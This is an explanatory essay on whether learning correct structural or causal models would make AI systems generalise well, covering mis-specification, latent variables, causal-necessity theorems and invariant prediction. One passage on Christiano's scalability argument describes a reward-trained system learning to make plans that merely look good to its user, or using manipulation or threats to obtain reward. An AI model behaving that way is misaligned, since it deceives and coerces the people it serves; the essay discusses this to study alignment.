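# Learning the correct structural model so that a learner generalises correctly, and why this is considered a long shot

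## What a structural model is and why its correctness would matter

What machine-learning systems learn from examples often stops working when conditions change. One proposed remedy is for a system to learn the *data-generating process*, meaning the real mechanisms that produce its training observations. A model that attempts this is a *structural model*. Its parts and links should match those of the data-generating process, so that changing one part of the model predicts what would happen if somebody changed the same part of the world. The equations of motion that weather forecasters solve are structural in this sense, but the rule "red sky at night, fair weather tomorrow" is not, even where it predicts well.

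The idea interests people who work on AI safety mainly because a structural model could capture how people's words and actions relate to their values. Nobody can read values directly from a dataset, but a system that modelled this relationship correctly might keep giving good answers in cases too complicated for any person to check.

### What ordinary training promises

The standard way to train a predictor is supervised learning. The learner receives pairs of an input x (an X-ray, say) and an answer y (pneumonia or no pneumonia). Its candidate models differ only in the values of some adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. Training searches for good values, most commonly by maximum likelihood, which favours the θ that makes the observed answers most probable. Engineers then test the chosen model on pairs they kept out of training.

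That score is evidence of how the learner will do on future cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the held-back pairs. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of the data a learner trained on and that of the data it meets in use. Even a small shift can cause errors. According to *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a network that has seen only forks with three to five tines will quite likely misjudge one with two or six. The post proposes training on more edge cases, which helps to the extent that somebody thought of them beforehand.

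The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a second limitation in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. Even without a shift, good training results guarantee only good average performance, and a system that makes one catastrophic decision in a quadrillion still has an excellent average.

Shifts are especially damaging when the learner relies on the wrong cue. Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds, and the scanner leaves a small mark in the corner of each image. The mark predicts pneumonia, so a learner that aims only at prediction will use it. The learner will also do well on held-back images from the same hospital, because the mark predicts pneumonia there too. But if another hospital scans everybody with the portable machine, every image has the mark, and it no longer helps to predict pneumonia. The mark is a *spurious feature*, one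 that predicts the target in training through a link that need not hold elsewhere. Each hospital is an *environment*, a setting with its own conditions in which people collect data.

### A straight line through a curve

Such failures can occur even with unlimited data. Jacob Steinhardt illustrates this in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* with a straight line fitted to part of a quadratic curve. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the true relationship is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the learner can fit only straight lines. With unlimited data, the best line is y = 2x − 2/3, which is within 2/3 of the true value throughout that range. At x = 10, it predicts about 19.3, but the true value is 100.

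Suppose the training inputs lie between 8 and 10 instead. The best line becomes y = 18x − 80.7. It is just as accurate within its training range, but at x = 0 it predicts −80.7 where the true value is 0. The slope is 2 or 18 depending on the range of the training inputs, so it makes no sense to ask which is the true one.

Overfitting is a different problem, in which a model is too flexible for the amount of data and fits the noise. Suppose the learner has the right family, quadratics, but only three noisy readings: 0.3 at x = 0, 0.8 at x = 1 and 4.4 at x = 2. Exactly one quadratic passes through all three, and it predicts about 145 at x = 10. With more readings, the prediction settles towards the correct value of 100. More readings don't correct the straight line's prediction, because they only estimate the same wrong value more precisely.

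In Steinhardt's terms, a model is *well-specified* if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution, and *mis-specified* if none does. The statisticians Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that when the true relation is curved, the slope of the best line depends on where the inputs lie, and that estimates of the slope vary from sample to sample even without noise. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) uses this to define a regression as well-specified if its parameters stay the same whatever the distribution of the inputs. It also cautions that perfect specification never occurs in practice and that real models differ only in how mis-specified they are. Usefully, this definition can be partly tested by refitting the regression on different portions of the data, though not for inputs outside the data.

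One way to compensate for a mis-specified model is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the cases the model will be used on. This requires knowing what those cases look like and having some training examples that resemble them. For example, no weighting of training points between 0 and 2 will produce a line that works between 8 and 10.

Well-specified models do much better. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) study shifts in which the inputs change but the relation between input and answer does not. They prove, under some regularity conditions, that plain maximum likelihood on the old data does as well on the new cases as any method could, up to a constant factor. Its excess error shrinks in proportion to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of training examples, and I_T and I_S are matrices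 measuring how much information the new and old kinds of case, respectively, give about the parameters. With enough data, a model from the right family will therefore predict the new cases well, which a model from the wrong family never will, but the amount needed can be very large. For the invented curve with steady noise on the readings, the formula implies that predicting between 8 and 10 from points between 0 and 2 takes roughly 16,000 times as many points as predicting between 0 and 2 equally well.

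A more flexible model family can help, but the data must still single out the right curve. A reader of Steinhardt's post argues that a capable enough system would compare different kinds of curve and soon settle on the quadratic, and Ge and colleagues likewise suggest that very large models make most problems "approximately" well-specified. However, I_S has an inverse only if the training data bear on every parameter, and the main theorem also assumes that the data single out one best fit. A family flexible enough to contain every plausible curve also contains curves that agree with x² up to 2 and take any values beyond that. The right curve is then not *identifiable*, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions do not fix it uniquely.

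The curve the learner ends up with then depends on its *prior*, which is its preference among explanations before it sees the data. This preference may be explicit or built into the training method, and it can favour the wrong explanation. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on how data shape what a model learns, cites theory according to which Bayesian inference sometimes favours a simpler, less accurate model over an accurate but more complex one.

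### Quantities that nobody observes

In the curve example, someone could at least measure y at x = 10. Steinhardt worries more about *latent variables*, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. A person's preferences are the standard example. One might infer what a good driver cares about from a recording of their driving, but the recording doesn't show those preferences directly.

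Economists handle this with structural equation models. Take a shopper choosing a drink. The input x holds the prices and some facts about the shopper, the latent variable z is how much the shopper would enjoy each drink, and y is the purchase. The model is a joint distribution p(y, z | x). Anyone who cares only about predicting purchases can add up over all the possible values of z:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y, z | x)

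After that, the model no longer contains z. Economists call the result the *reduced form*, and it predicts next week's purchases in the same shop as well as the model with z does.

It does lose something when the question concerns an *intervention*, an outside change to one variable or mechanism that leaves the other mechanisms as they were. Steinhardt's more serious example is the design of timber auctions, where a seller wants to know how firms would bid under rules that nobody has tried. The seller can predict bids under the old rules from past bids, but predicting bids under new rules requires an estimate of what the timber is worth to each firm, because that value stays the same when the rules change.

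Labelling z "utility" in the model doesn't make it represent utility. In the drinks example, suppose people want cold drinks on warm days but the data omit the temperature. Fitting the model will still yield a utility for every shopper. The model may attribute the taste for cold drinks to a recorded variable that happened to correlate with warm weather, give less certain estimates of everyone's tastes, or move the utilities of different drinks closer together so that chance can explain the variation. Steinhardt expects some mixture of these in practice. The predicted purchases can look accurate even though the inferred tastes are systematically wrong.

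People make mistakes, which further complicates learning their values. To infer values from choices, a learner needs an *error model*, an account of how a person's choices and statements differ from what the person values or what is true. If the error model is wrong, the whole model is mis-specified. One reader of the post wondered whether a well-specified model of a person would have to include every neuron.

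Steinhardt suggests changing the standard of success to whether a parameter value predicts well across many different distributions, including those that interventions would produce, because the "true" parameter may mean nothing in a mis-specified model. By this standard, any aspect of a utility function that could affect someone's action in some possible situation would have to be right. He concedes that it is unclear how to train for this, since nobody observes the situations that didn't happen.

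Another reader doubted that it gets around mis-specification at all, because a wrong model can also be wrong about hypothetical situations. The same reader pointed out that a correlation can hold very widely without being causal. Siblings' eye colours are correlated, for example, but putting coloured contact lenses on one sibling doesn't change the other's eye colour. So a wide variety of settings isn't enough for Steinhardt's standard unless it includes the relevant interventions, which he does require.

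### The proposal

Correct structure would matter for AI because people can train and test a system only on questions they can answer, as *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* points out, and the questions they most want help with may look quite different. Christiano's example on AXRP is an infrastructure bill, where even a thousand people reading two drafts might not be able to tell which is better. In other cases the test itself would be dangerous, so *Giving AIs safe motivations* relies on good behaviour carrying over from inputs that are safe to try. In both cases, the system has to extrapolate where its behaviour matters most. The proposal is to make that extrapolation trustworthy by getting the structure right. The learner would model how the world works, what people value and how their judgements go wrong, and fit this model to the cases that people can check. If the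 fitted structure matches the data-generating process, the answers to the uncheckable questions follow from the same mechanisms, just as a learner that has found y = x² from inputs no higher than 2 can work out the value at x = 10.

### Why being right would not be enough

Christiano has argued for years that a safety method also has to be one that people will use, which requires it to be competitive and scalable. A method is *competitive* if the resulting system is about as capable and as cheap as the best system built without the safety property. It is *scalable* if it continues to work as data, computing power and task difficulty grow. In the slides *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) asks for an "aligned analog" of whatever AI systems actually work, which would be nearly as efficient as the original and remain so as the ingredients improve. Without one, he expects developers to "skimp"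 on alignment and unaligned systems to gain influence. He explained on the AXRP podcast that a company that uses outputs it doesn't understand may outperform one that declines to, in which case the people willing to take that risk end up in control.

In *Scalable AI control*, an Arbital essay with the same title as the slides, Christiano describes methods that fail to scale. One gives the user a button that rewards the system for doing as the user asked. This works while the user can judge the results, but a sufficiently good party planner will learn to produce plans that look good to the user, and a more capable system might use manipulation or threats to get the reward. Another method trains a car to copy a human driver. However well it learns, the car will wait a few hundred milliseconds before reacting to brake lights, because people do, and it will fall behind cars trained to make trips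 safe and quick. Christiano would accept a technique that made deployment 1% harder, but he worries about techniques that need new insights every time AI improves.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by Evan Hubinger, argues that safety alone is not enough, because doing nothing is also quite safe, in that it causes no catastrophe directly, but it leaves the world facing the same risk as before. A safe but weak system could have the same problem, and structural models seem vulnerable to it. An economist can write down a sensible model of how shoppers choose among ten drinks, but modelling everything people might value is a far larger task, and the resulting model would have to compete with networks whose builders specify very little structure.

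Calling this approach a "long shot" is a judgement about its odds, not a proven result. Someone can accept that a correct structure would generalise and still doubt that data can reveal it, that anyone can write an adequate error model, that learners built around causal structure do better in tests, or that they can keep pace with large neural networks. Evidence could weaken one of these doubts without affecting the others. Christiano's doubts in 2021 were mostly about the error model. He said on AXRP that no data cleanly separate a person's limitations from their values, so the separation has to come from the prior or from modelling assumptions, and he did not think the assumptions available at the time were very good.

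## Why a correct causal model would generalise

Most doubts about the approach concern finding the right structure. The claim that the right structure would generalise is easier to defend, because it has been proved for a large class of shifts. However, the proofs depend on conditions, some of which are hard to meet for human values.

### One model for many altered worlds

The usual formal version of a structural model is the *causal Bayesian network*. It consists of a graph and a set of probabilities. The graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, and the arrows never form a loop. The variables with arrows into V_i are its parents, pa_i, and the network contains the probability of each value of V_i given each setting of its parents. Multiplying these together gives the joint distribution:

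P(v_1, …, v_n) = Π_i P(v_i | pa_i)

A network can satisfy this equation without being causal. To be causal, it must also give the right answer when somebody intervenes. The notation do(X = x) means that somebody forces the variables X to take the values x. The *truncated factorisation formula* gives the result by dropping the factors that belong to the forced variables:

P(v | do(x)) = Π_{i: V_i not in X} P(v_i | pa_i)

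This holds for every v that agrees with x, and any other v has probability 0. The factors for the forced variables drop out because those variables no longer depend on their parents, and the other factors stay the same.

In an invented example, C is a known cause of pneumonia, Y is the pneumonia and S is the scanner's mark, with arrows C → Y → S. C is 0 or 1 with equal chance, Y equals C 80% of the time, and S equals Y 95% of the time in training. Five probabilities specify the network, one for C and two each for Y and S. From these, the formula gives the distribution when nobody intervenes and under each of the 26 interventions that force one or more variables to a fixed value.

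Observing a variable and forcing it to take a value can change other probabilities differently. A doctor who sees the mark should think pneumonia 95% likely. If somebody stamps the mark on every image, the factor P(s | y) drops out, and the probability of pneumonia stays at 50%. Forcing Y to 1 raises the probability of the mark to 95% but leaves the probability of C at 50%, because forcing a variable doesn't change its causes.

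### What happens when the mark changes its meaning

Suppose S equals Y only 20% of the time after deployment. A predictor trained on both C and S learns to follow S, because S was right in 83% of the training cases where the two disagreed, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 20%. A predictor that uses C alone is 80% accurate in both training and deployment, because the link between C and Y hasn't changed.

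C is not always the better guide. If S agrees with Y a fraction q of the time in use, following S has accuracy q, so S does better than C when q is above 80%. A hospital where the mark's reliability fell from 95% to 85% would still do better with the mark. Someone who has the whole network and knows q can do at least as well as either rule by following S when q is above 80%, C when q is between 20% and 80%, and the opposite of S when q is below 20%.

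| How often S equals Y in use | Follow S | Follow C | Use the network, knowing q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 80% | 99% |
| 85% | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 5% | 80% | 95% |

So a structural model offers more than a rule to ignore spurious features. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, defends something closer to that rule. His theorem states that a predictor using only causal features has the lowest possible worst-case error, and that any predictor using spurious features has a higher one. The brief proof assumes that the mechanism producing Y never changes. If it changed so that Y equalled C only 30% of the time, the C rule's accuracy would fall to 30% while the S rule's stayed at 95%.

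### From a correct model to good decisions, and back

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the most general treatment of the question. In its setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The agent's policy maps observations to decisions. Its *regret*, δ, is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best policy. After a shift, the agent knows what the shift was but cannot retrain.

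Their Theorem 3 gives the formal argument for learning causal structure. Given the exact causal network, one can work out the best policy for any utility over its variables, after any intervention that replaces a variable's mechanism with a new one. If each probability in the network is off by at most a small ε, the resulting regret grows only in proportion to ε. In the example, if the network puts the agreement between C and Y at 75% instead of 80%, and q is 78%, the agent will wrongly prefer S to C and lose two percentage points of accuracy. This error can't lower accuracy by more than five points, whatever the value of q.

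Prediction errors that are in proportion to the errors in a model can still be large, because errors can add up across a large model. If each of ten steps in a plan works 99% of the time and the model estimates 98% for each, it gives the whole plan an 82% chance of success when the true figure is 90%.

Richens and Everitt's main result runs in the opposite direction. They prove that an agent which does well after enough different shifts must already have the information in a causal model. The proof needs several assumptions:

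- The agent's decision doesn't influence the parts of the environment that its utility depends on. Diagnosing a patient meets this condition, but treating one doesn't.
- The best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. Otherwise an agent could do well everywhere while knowing nothing about them.
- Each variable has a finite number of values, and the set of variables includes all their common causes.
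- The agent copes with every mixture of *local interventions* on the environment's variables, including those it never observes.

A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to 1, adding 3 to it or flipping it. A mixture of local interventions applies one chosen at random. Richens and Everitt chose this class because one can describe such interventions without knowing the graph. The shift in the example is such a mixture, since flipping S with probability 5/6 lowers its agreement with Y from 95% to 20%.

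Theorem 1 states that, under these assumptions and for "almost all" environments, the optimal policies for all such shifts determine the graph and the joint distribution of every variable that influences the utility, including through the agent's decision. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters, for example, when a variable changes only the spread of the outcomes and the agent's utility depends only on their average.

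The proof is a procedure for reading the network off the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on Y without observing anything, and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An investigator wants to know the probability that Y = 1 when somebody forces C to 1. Telling the agent about that intervention and watching it bet on 1 shows only that the probability is above a half. So the investigator describes a lottery. With probability q somebody will force C to 1, and otherwise somebody will force Y to 0. An optimal agent bets on 1 when q is high and on 0 when q is low. It is indifferent where

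0.6q = 1 − q

Here 0.6 is the advantage of betting on 1 if C is forced to 1 (0.8 − 0.2), and the advantage of betting on 0 in the other case is 1. The agent therefore switches at q = 0.625. For an unknown probability p, the agent switches at q = 1/(2p), so the investigator can calculate p = 0.8 from the switching point alone. The same procedure with C forced to 0 gives 0.2. The two answers differ, so C must influence Y, and since the graph has no loops, Y doesn't influence C. In larger networks, the investigator starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards.

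Theorem 2 covers agents that are good but not optimal. If the agent's regret never exceeds δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities stay below a bound that is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly while δ is small. In the betting example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the investigator's estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. The investigator can also miss weak causal links entirely. If forcing C moved the probability of Y only from 0.48 to 0.52, this agent could bet either way in both cases, and the investigator would see no sign of the link.

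Richens and Everitt also tried the procedure on simulated data from 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables. They recovered the graph and the joint distribution from the policies and measured how the average errors depended on the regret bound, using random guessing as a baseline. This checks that the method works in very small worlds where the investigator knows the utility function and can present any shift, but it isn't evidence about what large trained networks contain.

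They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. If the doctor can assess these patients accurately without trial and error, and could do so after any other such change, then the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. The theorems together also imply that an agent robust enough at one task has the information needed for any other task that depends on the same variables.

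### Agents that act on their environment

The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment rules out most robots and game-playing systems. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result without this assumption. The agent moves among a finite number of states. When it takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P_ss′(a). These probabilities stay constant over time, and the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. "World model" has many meanings (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026), but here it means an estimate of these transition probabilities.

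Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and n is the goal's depth. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

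√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 10% and a depth of 101, the bound is about 0.075. At a depth of 10,001, it falls to 0.0075. The bound is much less useful for rare events. When P is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times P, so the agent may be competent by this definition and still have learned nothing about a rare disaster.

The method for recovering the probabilities resembles the lottery. The investigator gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways, for example to try action a in state s n times and reach s′ either at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the two. The value of k at which the agent changes its first move shows roughly how often s′ follows. Richens and colleagues prove that no such procedure can work for agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action,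 because such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything useful about the probabilities.

They tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents violated the theorem's assumptions, since each failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agent could handle. Nayebi (2026) later proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that low average regret is enough, even for agents that choose partly at random.

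Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state. However, Cifuentes points out that the goals still refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result can fail. For example, if every state produces the same observation, an agent can be optimal at all such goals without knowing anything about the underlying states.

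These results also show that competence at long tasks requires knowledge of what one's actions do, which is less than a full causal model. Suppose the state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X influences Y within each time step. The transition probabilities give the likelihood of each pair of values after each action, and an agent can plan perfectly with them. In almost all cases, however, they are equally compatible with Y influencing X. The direction matters only when somebody intervenes on one of the two variables. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. A system can therefore plan very well without the causal knowledge that would keep its answers correct after a shift.

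Nayebi finds the same gap and also shows that the recovered probabilities are not, in general, enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently.

### Shifts that are not interventions

Some shifts are not changes in a mechanism. Richens and Everitt name two kinds that interventions don't naturally represent, one of which is a change in the set of variables. For example, a network with no variable for a new disease gives no predictions about that disease, however accurate its other parts are.

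The other is selection. Suppose a hospital settles the easy cases by other means and uses the predictor only when C and S disagree. Every mechanism is the same as in training, but the accuracy of the C rule falls from 80% to 17%, because S is usually right in these cases. The full network still gives the correct probability of Y for each pair of C and S under this selection. But if the hospital selected patients on something related to Y that the network omits, the network would also have to represent the selection process to remain correct.

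### When nobody tells the agent what changed

Richens and Everitt's assumption that the agent knows which shift occurred does not weaken their claim that causal knowledge is necessary. An agent that can handle shifts without being told about them could also handle them when told, by ignoring the information, so the theorem applies to it too. But the assumption matters a lot for whether a correct model would help in practice, because Theorem 3 requires a description of the shift as well as the model.

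In the pneumonia example, suppose a new hospital can observe C and S for its patients but doesn't yet know who has pneumonia. C and S agreed 77% of the time in training, and now they agree 32% of the time. If the mark has changed, the network implies that S now equals Y 20% of the time, and the predictor should follow C. If instead the disease has changed, so that Y equals C only 30% of the time while the mark is as reliable as before, the predictor should follow S. Both explanations fit the new observations exactly. Even a perfect model of the old conditions isn't enough to tell which is right without some confirmed diagnoses or a prior about which mechanism is more likely to change.

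In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that have to work out the change from their own experience. They prove that if two settings call for different actions in the same state, an agent that is close to optimal in both must reach that state with a different memory in each. No agent can do this when the two settings produce identical observations, as in the hospital. An agent that can tell the settings apart also doesn't necessarily have a model of them. According to the paper, the effects of actions can be recovered from the agent's memory only if that memory is also sufficient to evaluate an extra family of goals that test one-step predictions.

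An agent can plan under this uncertainty by keeping probabilities over both the current state and the possible shifts, and updating them as evidence arrives. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows that standard planning algorithms can still exploit the structure of the problem when an agent does this. But the agent has to start with a set of possible shifts, and a shift outside that set would mislead it.

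A learned model may also be used outside the conditions it can handle without any warning. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) describes a system that learns from recordings of several agents whose actions include deliberate randomness. With more randomness, the recovered graphs became sharper and errors under adversarial conditions fell by orders of magnitude. But the system's guarantees don't extend to changes in the layout of the environment, and a user can't tell from the model alone whether a new deployment falls within them.

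### How much of the model has to be right

Theorem 3 allows small errors throughout the network, which matters because the argument would be of little use if it needed a perfect model. *Structural Estimation Under Misspecification* (Andrews, Barahona and colleagues, 2023) considers models in which some parts may be badly wrong, and its results are fairly encouraging.

Andrews and colleagues consider an economist who wants to estimate the effect of one variable on another when unrecorded factors influence both. For example, beer sellers may charge more when demand is high, so comparing prices with sales doesn't directly show how buyers respond to price. The researchers find that the model must be flexible enough to describe the effect of price approximately correctly, but it need not be right about the role of the control variables, the other recorded facts that the economist adjusts for.

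If the model is wrong about the controls, though, reliable estimates require a condition that Andrews and colleagues call *strong exclusion*. Meeting it depends on having enough *instruments* that are unrelated to the controls. An instrument is something that affects sales only by changing the price, as a change in the cost of barley might.

So a partly wrong structural model can reliably answer a particular question if it is roughly right about the relevant link and there is suitable outside variation. A system learning human values could be wrong about much of psychology and still be useful, but it would have to be roughly right about how people's values relate to what they say and do. That link is the hardest part of the model to write down, and it isn't obvious what outside variation could serve as an instrument for it.

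### What the necessity theorem implies for research

People can draw two quite different lessons from the theorem that robust agents must have learned causal structure.

The theorem can be used to argue for learning causal structure directly. If broad robustness requires the information in a causal model, a method that never acquires this information can't be broadly robust, however well it scores on held-out data. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Since a system has to learn a model anyway, they see less reason to avoid the difficulty of building one explicitly, and an explicit model is easier to inspect and plan with. Richens and Everitt add that several proposed definitions of harm, deception and manipulation are stated in causal terms, so safety methods based on them need a causal model.

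But the theorem holds for any agent architecture and training method. That suggests capable systems will acquire causal structure without any special method, because developers want them to work in many environments. Richens and Everitt mention a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello that developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training distribution. If this is typical, safety researchers might do better to extract causal models from ordinary systems than to build systems that compete with them.

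This second lesson assumes that the systems in question will cope with the relevant shifts, which the theorem doesn't establish. Training for success across many environments tends to favour causal knowledge, but Richens and Everitt warn that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data fail to identify. Nayebi similarly argues that, to perform well, an agent needs to represent only the distinctions that its tasks test.

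Developers test systems hard on physics, software and customer behaviour, so it would be surprising if capable systems lacked good models of those. But developers can't test a system on cases where people's judgements differ from their values in ways nobody can detect, so an extremely capable system could still have the wrong model of how judgements relate to values. The extraction procedure wouldn't obviously help, because it recovers whatever influences the agent's utility. If that utility is human approval, the procedure recovers both people's values and their mistakes, without distinguishing them.

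This weakens the argument for aiming at structure less, but that argument also has a gap. The theorem gives no reason to think that a learner designed around causal structure would find the right structure where an ordinary network failed. If several structures fit the data equally well, neither kind of learner can identify the right one from the data alone. The specially designed learner then has an advantage only if its designers supply correct assumptions that the data don't contain.

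## Why accurate prediction does not reveal the structure

High accuracy on held-out data is weak evidence that a learner has the right structure. A wrong structure can predict exactly the same observations as the right one, and then more data of the same kind will never be enough to distinguish them. A wrong structure can also predict only slightly worse, and then the difference has little effect on training.

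### Structures that fit the same data

Suppose two variables, X and Y, are each 1 half the time and agree 90% of the time. X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or a hidden variable may cause both, with X and Y each matching it about 95% of the time. Under all three structures, X and Y are both 1 in 45% of observations, both 0 in 45%, and different in 10%, so more observations of X and Y would not show which structure is correct.

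A learner that guesses Y from X will be right 90% of the time whichever structure is true. The structures come apart only when somebody intervenes:

| True structure | Chance that Y = 1 after somebody sets X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 after somebody sets Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

X could also affect Y directly while a hidden cause affects both. In that case, the observations allow the probability that Y = 1 after somebody sets X to 1 to be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. In the half of cases where X would have been 1 anyway, Y is 1 nine times out of ten, which contributes 0.45. In the other half, nobody has seen what Y would be if X were 1, so that half could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5.

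Observing more variables sometimes narrows the set of possible structures. In the pneumonia example, the known cause C and the scanner's mark S agree 77% of the time, but they are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis. If C and S were separate causes of pneumonia, they would normally be unrelated across all patients, so the data are evidence against that structure. The data don't show whether C causes the disease and the disease causes the mark, whether both arrows run the other way, or whether the disease causes both. When every variable is directly linked to every other, observations don't determine the direction of any link unless the researcher assumes something about the form of the mechanisms. Ten such variables have 3,628,800 possible causal orders, and each order can reproduce the data exactly.

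Sometimes the problem is the kind of data collected. Steinhardt and Evans, in a follow-up to Steinhardt's post on mis-specification, give the example of a politician whose support rises by two percentage points after a speech. If pollsters question different people each time, their figures can't show whether 2% of voters switched to her, or 6% switched to her while 4% switched away. Questioning the same voters twice would settle this without any experiment.

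### A wrong structure can cost almost no accuracy

Even where the data favour the right structure, they may favour it only slightly. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A perfect model of the goal predicts all 100, but a model that has the right goal and is wrong about two of the days predicts only 98. Choosing the more accurate of the two imperfect models would mean choosing the one that is completely wrong about the person's motivation.

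Scoring the models on their stated probabilities doesn't necessarily help. The usual measure is the log score, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boredom model gives boring work a 99% probability every day. Its log score over the 100 days is about −5.6, mostly because of the one day it gets wrong. A goal model that gives the right action a 94% probability every day scores worse, at about −6.2. It would need to give the right action a probability of about 95% to score better than the boredom model.

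The two models still have very different implications. Somebody who believed the boredom model might offer the person more boring work, while somebody who believed the goal model would look for a faster way to reach the goal.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is richer than this. Someone studying for an exam behaves differently in many details from someone reading for pleasure, so a model with the right goal should predict those details better and get a better log score. They call the objection reasonable but offer a historical counterexample. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, and researchers expected language models built on trees to get better log scores than models that treat a sentence as a plain sequence of words. The sequence models scored better. The large language models that have since replaced them don't have a built-in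 grammar either.

One possible remedy is to prioritise accuracy on the predictions that depend most on the person's goals, such as the one for day 100. But identifying these predictions requires some idea of what those goals might be, which is part of what the learner was supposed to find out.

### Interventions

Where experiments are possible, they can be very efficient. In the two-variable example, a researcher could set X to 1 in 20 trials and conclude that X causes Y if Y is 1 in at least 15 of them. If the true chance that Y is 1 is either 0.9 or 0.5, this rule is wrong at most about 2% of the time. *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2006) proves that, with perfect data and no hidden common causes, randomising one variable at a time settles the structure of N variables in at most N−1 experiments, so 100 variables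 need at most 99.

A language model that only predicts text can still learn what other people found by intervening, because its training text includes reports of experiments. But somebody must have been able to set the relevant variable without changing the others. Doctors can do this with a drug by randomising who receives it, whereas nobody can set a person's values to a chosen level and record what the person then says and does.

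### Comparing environments

Differences between hospitals, years or countries can sometimes take the place of experiments. If conditions vary in many ways but the mechanism that produces Y stays the same, then Y depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, while its relation to other variables often changes. *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) turned this into a method called *invariant causal prediction*. The method tests, for every possible set of candidate variables, whether Y depends on that set in the same way in every environment, and reports only the variables that belong to every set that passed.

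In the pneumonia example, half the patients at hospital A have the cause C, and the mark matches the disease 95% of the time. At hospital B, 20% have C, and the mark matches 60% of the time. Patients with C have an 80% chance of pneumonia at both hospitals. The mark alone fails the test because patients with it have a 95% chance of pneumonia at A and a 41% chance at B. The combination of C and the mark also fails, because patients with both have a 99% chance at A and an 86% chance at B. The empty set, which uses no variables, fails because pneumonia affects 50% of patients at A and 32% at B. Only C by itself passes, so the method reports C.

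If half the patients at B had C as well, pneumonia would be equally common at both hospitals. The empty set would then pass too, and the method would report nothing. The method guarantees, at a chosen confidence level such as 95%, that everything it reports is a direct cause of Y, but it may miss causes if the environments don't differ enough.

The guarantee assumes that the mechanism of Y stays the same across environments. In its basic form, it also assumes that no hidden variable influences both Y and the candidate causes. Someone also has to supply a list of meaningful candidates. Thirty candidates already give more than a billion sets to test, and an image has far more than 30 pixels, none of which is a plausible cause of anything on its own.

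*Invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, is an attempt to apply the same idea to raw inputs such as images. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, split the learner into a function Φ, which turns the input into a representation, and a function w, which turns the representation into a prediction. If R_e is the average error in environment e, training should solve

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

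subject to w being the best possible choice for that Φ in every environment separately.

A representation that contains only C satisfies the condition, but one that includes the scanner's mark will usually violate it, because the best use of the mark differs between hospitals. The exact condition is hard to enforce, so the practical version adds a penalty that grows with how steeply the error in each environment changes with w.

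*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) analyses how many environments this requires. In its model, some features have the same relation to the answer in every environment, and d other features have a relation that varies. The paper proves that with linear predictors and d or fewer environments, IRM can select a predictor that uses the varying features. With more than d environments that differ in enough ways, IRM's best solution is the intended one.

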